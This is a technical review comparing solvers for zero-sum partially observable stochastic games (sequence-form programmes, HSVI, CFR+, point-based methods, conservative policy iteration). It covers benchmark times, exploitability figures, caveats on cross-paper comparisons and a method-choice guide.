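| Competitive Tiger | 2 | 4 and 4 | 3 | −0.66 to 0.66 | 22,621 | 5.6 billion |
| Recycling | 4 | 3 and 3 | 2 | −0.39 to 0.5 | 1,555 | 12 million |
| MABC | 4 | 2 and 2 | 2 | 0 to 0.1 | 341 | 349,525 |
| Matching Pennies | 3 | 2 and 2 | 1 | −1 to 2 | 31 | 1,023 |

Exploitability is measured in units of reward, so the same value can be large in one game and small in another. Over ten stages, total rewards range from 0 to 1 in MABC and span 20 units in Adversarial Tiger.

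### The whole-game programme against HSVI and CFR+

*HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* tests the sequence-form linear programme and CFR+, using implementations from the OpenSpiel library and allowing each run one hour on a laptop processor. The table gives the longest horizon at which the linear programme finished for each game, plus Recycling at horizon 5. Percentages show the gap remaining after an hour between what the two players' policies guarantee, as a share of the largest possible spread of total rewards.

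| Game | Horizon | Sequence-form programme | HSVI | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive Tiger | 4 | 14 min | 4.8% | no result |
| Recycling | 4 | 13 s | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Recycling | 5 | no result | 10.7% | no result |
| Adversarial Tiger | 4 | 8 s | 2.6% | 13 min |
| MABC | 4 | 3 s | 4.4% | 47 min |
| Matching Pennies | 6 | 2 s | 8 min | 1 min |

The linear programme was fastest or tied for fastest in every case it finished, including the shorter horizons, even though it computed exact solutions while the other two methods only had to bring the gap below 1%. HSVI also had the advantage of merging equivalent histories, which is why it could still make progress on Recycling at horizons 5 and 6.

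The solver finished the linear programme for Competitive Tiger at horizon 4 but not the smaller one for Recycling at horizon 5. Recycling has fewer histories per player (1,555 against 1,885), and its payoff matrix has at most 16 million entries, compared with 48 million. Size alone therefore does not explain the failure, and a different solver or a better way of building the matrix might change which programmes can be solved.

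### Point-based methods and the sequential backup

In 2025, Escudie and colleagues compared three variants of PBVI with HSVI and CFR+, with a two-hour limit. CFR+ ran out of memory on Competitive Tiger from horizon 4, on Recycling from horizon 5, and on Adversarial Tiger and MABC from horizon 7. HSVI ran out of time on most games at horizon 4. All but one of the PBVI runs at horizon 10 finished, but the exploitability calculations exceeded their budget, so the quality of those policies is unknown.

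The pruning settings greatly affected exploitability in some games. In a pursuit game on a two-by-two grid at horizon 4, with rewards between −100 and 0 per stage, the three variants had exploitabilities of 37, 48 and 1.

The next step was the sequential backup, which splits each stage into one linear programme per player. Escudie and colleagues ran it within the same PBVI scheme as the 2025 backup. Each table cell gives the running time and the exploitability.

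| Game | Horizon | Sequential backup | 2025 backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Tiger | 7 | 264 s, 0.00 | 485 s, 0.02 |
| Adversarial Tiger | 10 | 287 s, 0.02 | 7,648 s, 0.05 |
| Recycling | 3 | 27 s, 0.00 | 5 s, 0.00 |
| Recycling | 4 | 36 s, 0.01 | 15 s, 0.01 |
| Recycling | 10 | 1,616 s, 0.00 | 23,798 s, 0.05 |
| MABC | 7 | 178 s, 0.00 | 3,298 s, 0.04 |
| Competitive Tiger | 7 | 450 s, 0.08 | 1,685 s, 0.06 |

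The sequential backup is almost 27 times faster on Adversarial Tiger at horizon 10, but slower on Recycling at horizons 3 and 4, possibly because its extra steps save time only when the programmes are large. In the paper's table, the older backup has the lower exploitability on Competitive Tiger at horizons 4, 5 and 7. This contradicts the paper's claim that the sequential backup has equal or lower exploitability on all benchmarks at the largest horizons. On Adversarial Tiger at horizon 14, the sequential backup took 1,840 seconds and still left an exploitability of 0.18.

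### Conservative policy iteration at long horizons

In October 2026, Escudie and colleagues tested conservative policy iteration at horizons of up to 100.

| Game | Horizon | Conservative policy iteration | PBVI | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MABC | 10 | 100 s, 0.01 | 637 s, 0.01 | 380 s, 0.02 |
| MABC | 100 | 1,920 s, 0.03 | timeout | 10,042 s, 0.2 |
| Recycling | 10 | 505 s, 0.07 | 3,232 s, 0.06 | 1,249 s, 0.15 |
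| Recycling | 100 | 4,180 s, 0.68 | timeout | 13,087 s, 2 |
| Adversarial Tiger | 10 | 824 s, 0.24 | 956 s, 0.18 | 3,901 s, 0.3 |
| Matching Pennies | 50 | 217 s, 0.00 | timeout | 718 s, 0.03 |

At horizon 100, it was faster and less exploitable than CFR+, though not necessarily close to optimal. The value of Recycling at that horizon is about 4.9, so an exploitability of 0.68 is about 14% of the value, and an exploitability of 2 is about 41%. On MABC, which has a value of about 1.06, the two exploitabilities are 3% and 19% of the value.

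The Matching Pennies result is less impressive than it looks because the benchmark can be solved by hand. Neither player learns anything about the other, so each round is the same game, worth 1/5, and 50 rounds are worth 10. The benchmark mainly tests whether a program can exploit this repetition.

The times for CFR+ include separate calculations to measure its exploitability, whereas conservative policy iteration gets its exploitability estimate from values it has already computed. Without these measurements, CFR+ takes 556 seconds instead of 3,901 on Adversarial Tiger at horizon 10. This is faster than conservative policy iteration, which takes 824 seconds, but CFR+ still has higher exploitability. On MABC at horizon 10, the time for CFR+ falls from 380 to 122 seconds. The paper gives no times without measurement for horizon 100, so measurement may account for part of the fivefold difference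 on MABC. Measurement time does not affect the difference in exploitability, but the paper describes its exploitability figures as approximate.

### What merging histories changed

The October 2026 version of CFR+ works on groups of equivalent histories instead of the full game tree. It finished on games where CFR+ had run out of memory in 2025. It took 239 seconds on Recycling at horizon 5, and ran Adversarial Tiger and MABC to horizon 10 and beyond.

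The old failures are therefore weak evidence about regret minimisation itself. On Adversarial Tiger at horizon 7, the two players together have about 180,000 combinations of a history and an action, so the regrets fit into a few megabytes. The game tree is far larger, with 191 million pairs of histories at the last stage alone. The earlier program probably ran out of memory because it stored this tree.

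The October paper also reports runs without pruning, which for these two methods presumably means without merging. On Recycling at horizon 5, conservative policy iteration takes 213 seconds with merging and 5,146 without it, and CFR+ takes 239 seconds with merging and 7,611 without it. Merging therefore makes conservative policy iteration 24 times faster and CFR+ 32 times faster, a much larger effect than the 12% difference between the two methods when both use merging.

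In a game, a merge kept through all iterations must be valid for every policy of the opponent. In the signalled coin, for example, if player 1 always picks heads, both signals leave player 2 with the same belief, and a program might treat them as equivalent. They are no longer equivalent once player 1 mixes.

### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Dibangoye is an author of all four papers, and Escudie is the first author of three. Shared authorship does not make the results wrong, but this comparison includes no results from an outside group, and the baselines vary from paper to paper. On Recycling at horizon 10, the 2025 version of PBVI took 23,798 seconds in the sequential paper and 3,232 seconds in the October paper, with exploitabilities of 0.05 and 0.06, although both papers name the same type of processor. The sequential backup is fifteen times as fast as the slower of these PBVI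 runs, but only twice as fast as the other. On MABC at horizon 10, the baseline ran out of time in one paper and finished in 637 seconds in the other.

The two papers do not always use the same version of a game. Matching Pennies at horizon 10 has a value of 1.8 in the 2025 tables and 2.0 in the October 2026 tables, so the later version has one more round with a payoff. The other games that appear in both papers have matching values at short horizons.

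The October paper has no column for the sequential backup, so comparing it with conservative policy iteration means using results from different papers. The sequential backup does much better on Adversarial Tiger at horizon 10 (287 seconds and 0.02, against 824 seconds and 0.24), but conservative policy iteration does better on MABC (100 seconds and 0.01, against 1,377 seconds and 0.05). Different stopping rules could account for some of these differences.

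The most serious omission from the main tables of all three papers by Escudie and colleagues is the whole-game linear programme. In the older experiments, it solved MABC, Adversarial Tiger and Recycling at horizon 4 exactly in 3, 8 and 13 seconds. In the later papers, the fastest runs of PBVI or conservative policy iteration took 15, 10 and 15 seconds and gave approximate solutions. On Competitive Tiger at horizon 4, however, the sequential backup took 60 seconds to reach an exploitability of 0.01, while the linear programme took 14 minutes. A fair test would run all the methods on one machine and also merge histories for the linear programme, as Gilpin and Sandholm did for poker.

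The poker results come from researchers outside this group and show that merged linear programmes and CFR+ can both solve very large games. But poker has public bets and few private signals, so its running times do not indicate how long it would take to solve a game like MABC, where each player gets a new private signal at every stage.

### A decision guide

| Problem | First choice | When to change |
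|---|---|---|
| One decision maker, visible state, finite horizon | Backward induction | If a limit applies to expected costs or frequencies, use an occupancy programme |
| One decision maker, hidden state | Occupancy programme over histories, or over beliefs if many histories share one | For many starting beliefs, use supporting vectors; for long horizons, use point-based methods |
| Two opponents who both see the state | Backward induction with one small matrix game per state and stage | If one player controls the transitions, a single linear programme also works |
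| Two opponents with private information and up to one or two thousand histories each | Sequence-form programme | If memory or time runs out, merge histories, then try double oracle |
| The same with many more histories | CFR+ on merged histories | If progress stalls or the horizon is long, try a stage-by-stage method |

The limit of one or two thousand histories comes from running OpenSpiel on a laptop. A sparse payoff matrix or a better solver can raise it considerably.

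For larger games, it is unclear which method is best. CFR+ is the easiest to program and has the strongest record outside these benchmarks. The sequential backup is worth trying at horizons of around 5 to 12, and conservative policy iteration at longer horizons, especially if many histories are equivalent. HSVI is slower, but while it runs, its upper and lower bounds show how far the current solution can be from the optimum.

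Before using any method on a long game, it makes sense to test it on a version with two or three stages and compare the value with that from the sequence-form programme. If the values disagree, there is a mistake in the model or the code. For Adversarial Tiger, the correct values are −0.40 at horizon 2 and −0.56 at horizon 3. At the full horizon, a separate program should compute a best response to each final policy, which can reveal unsafe tie-breaking that does not show up in the solver's own value estimate.
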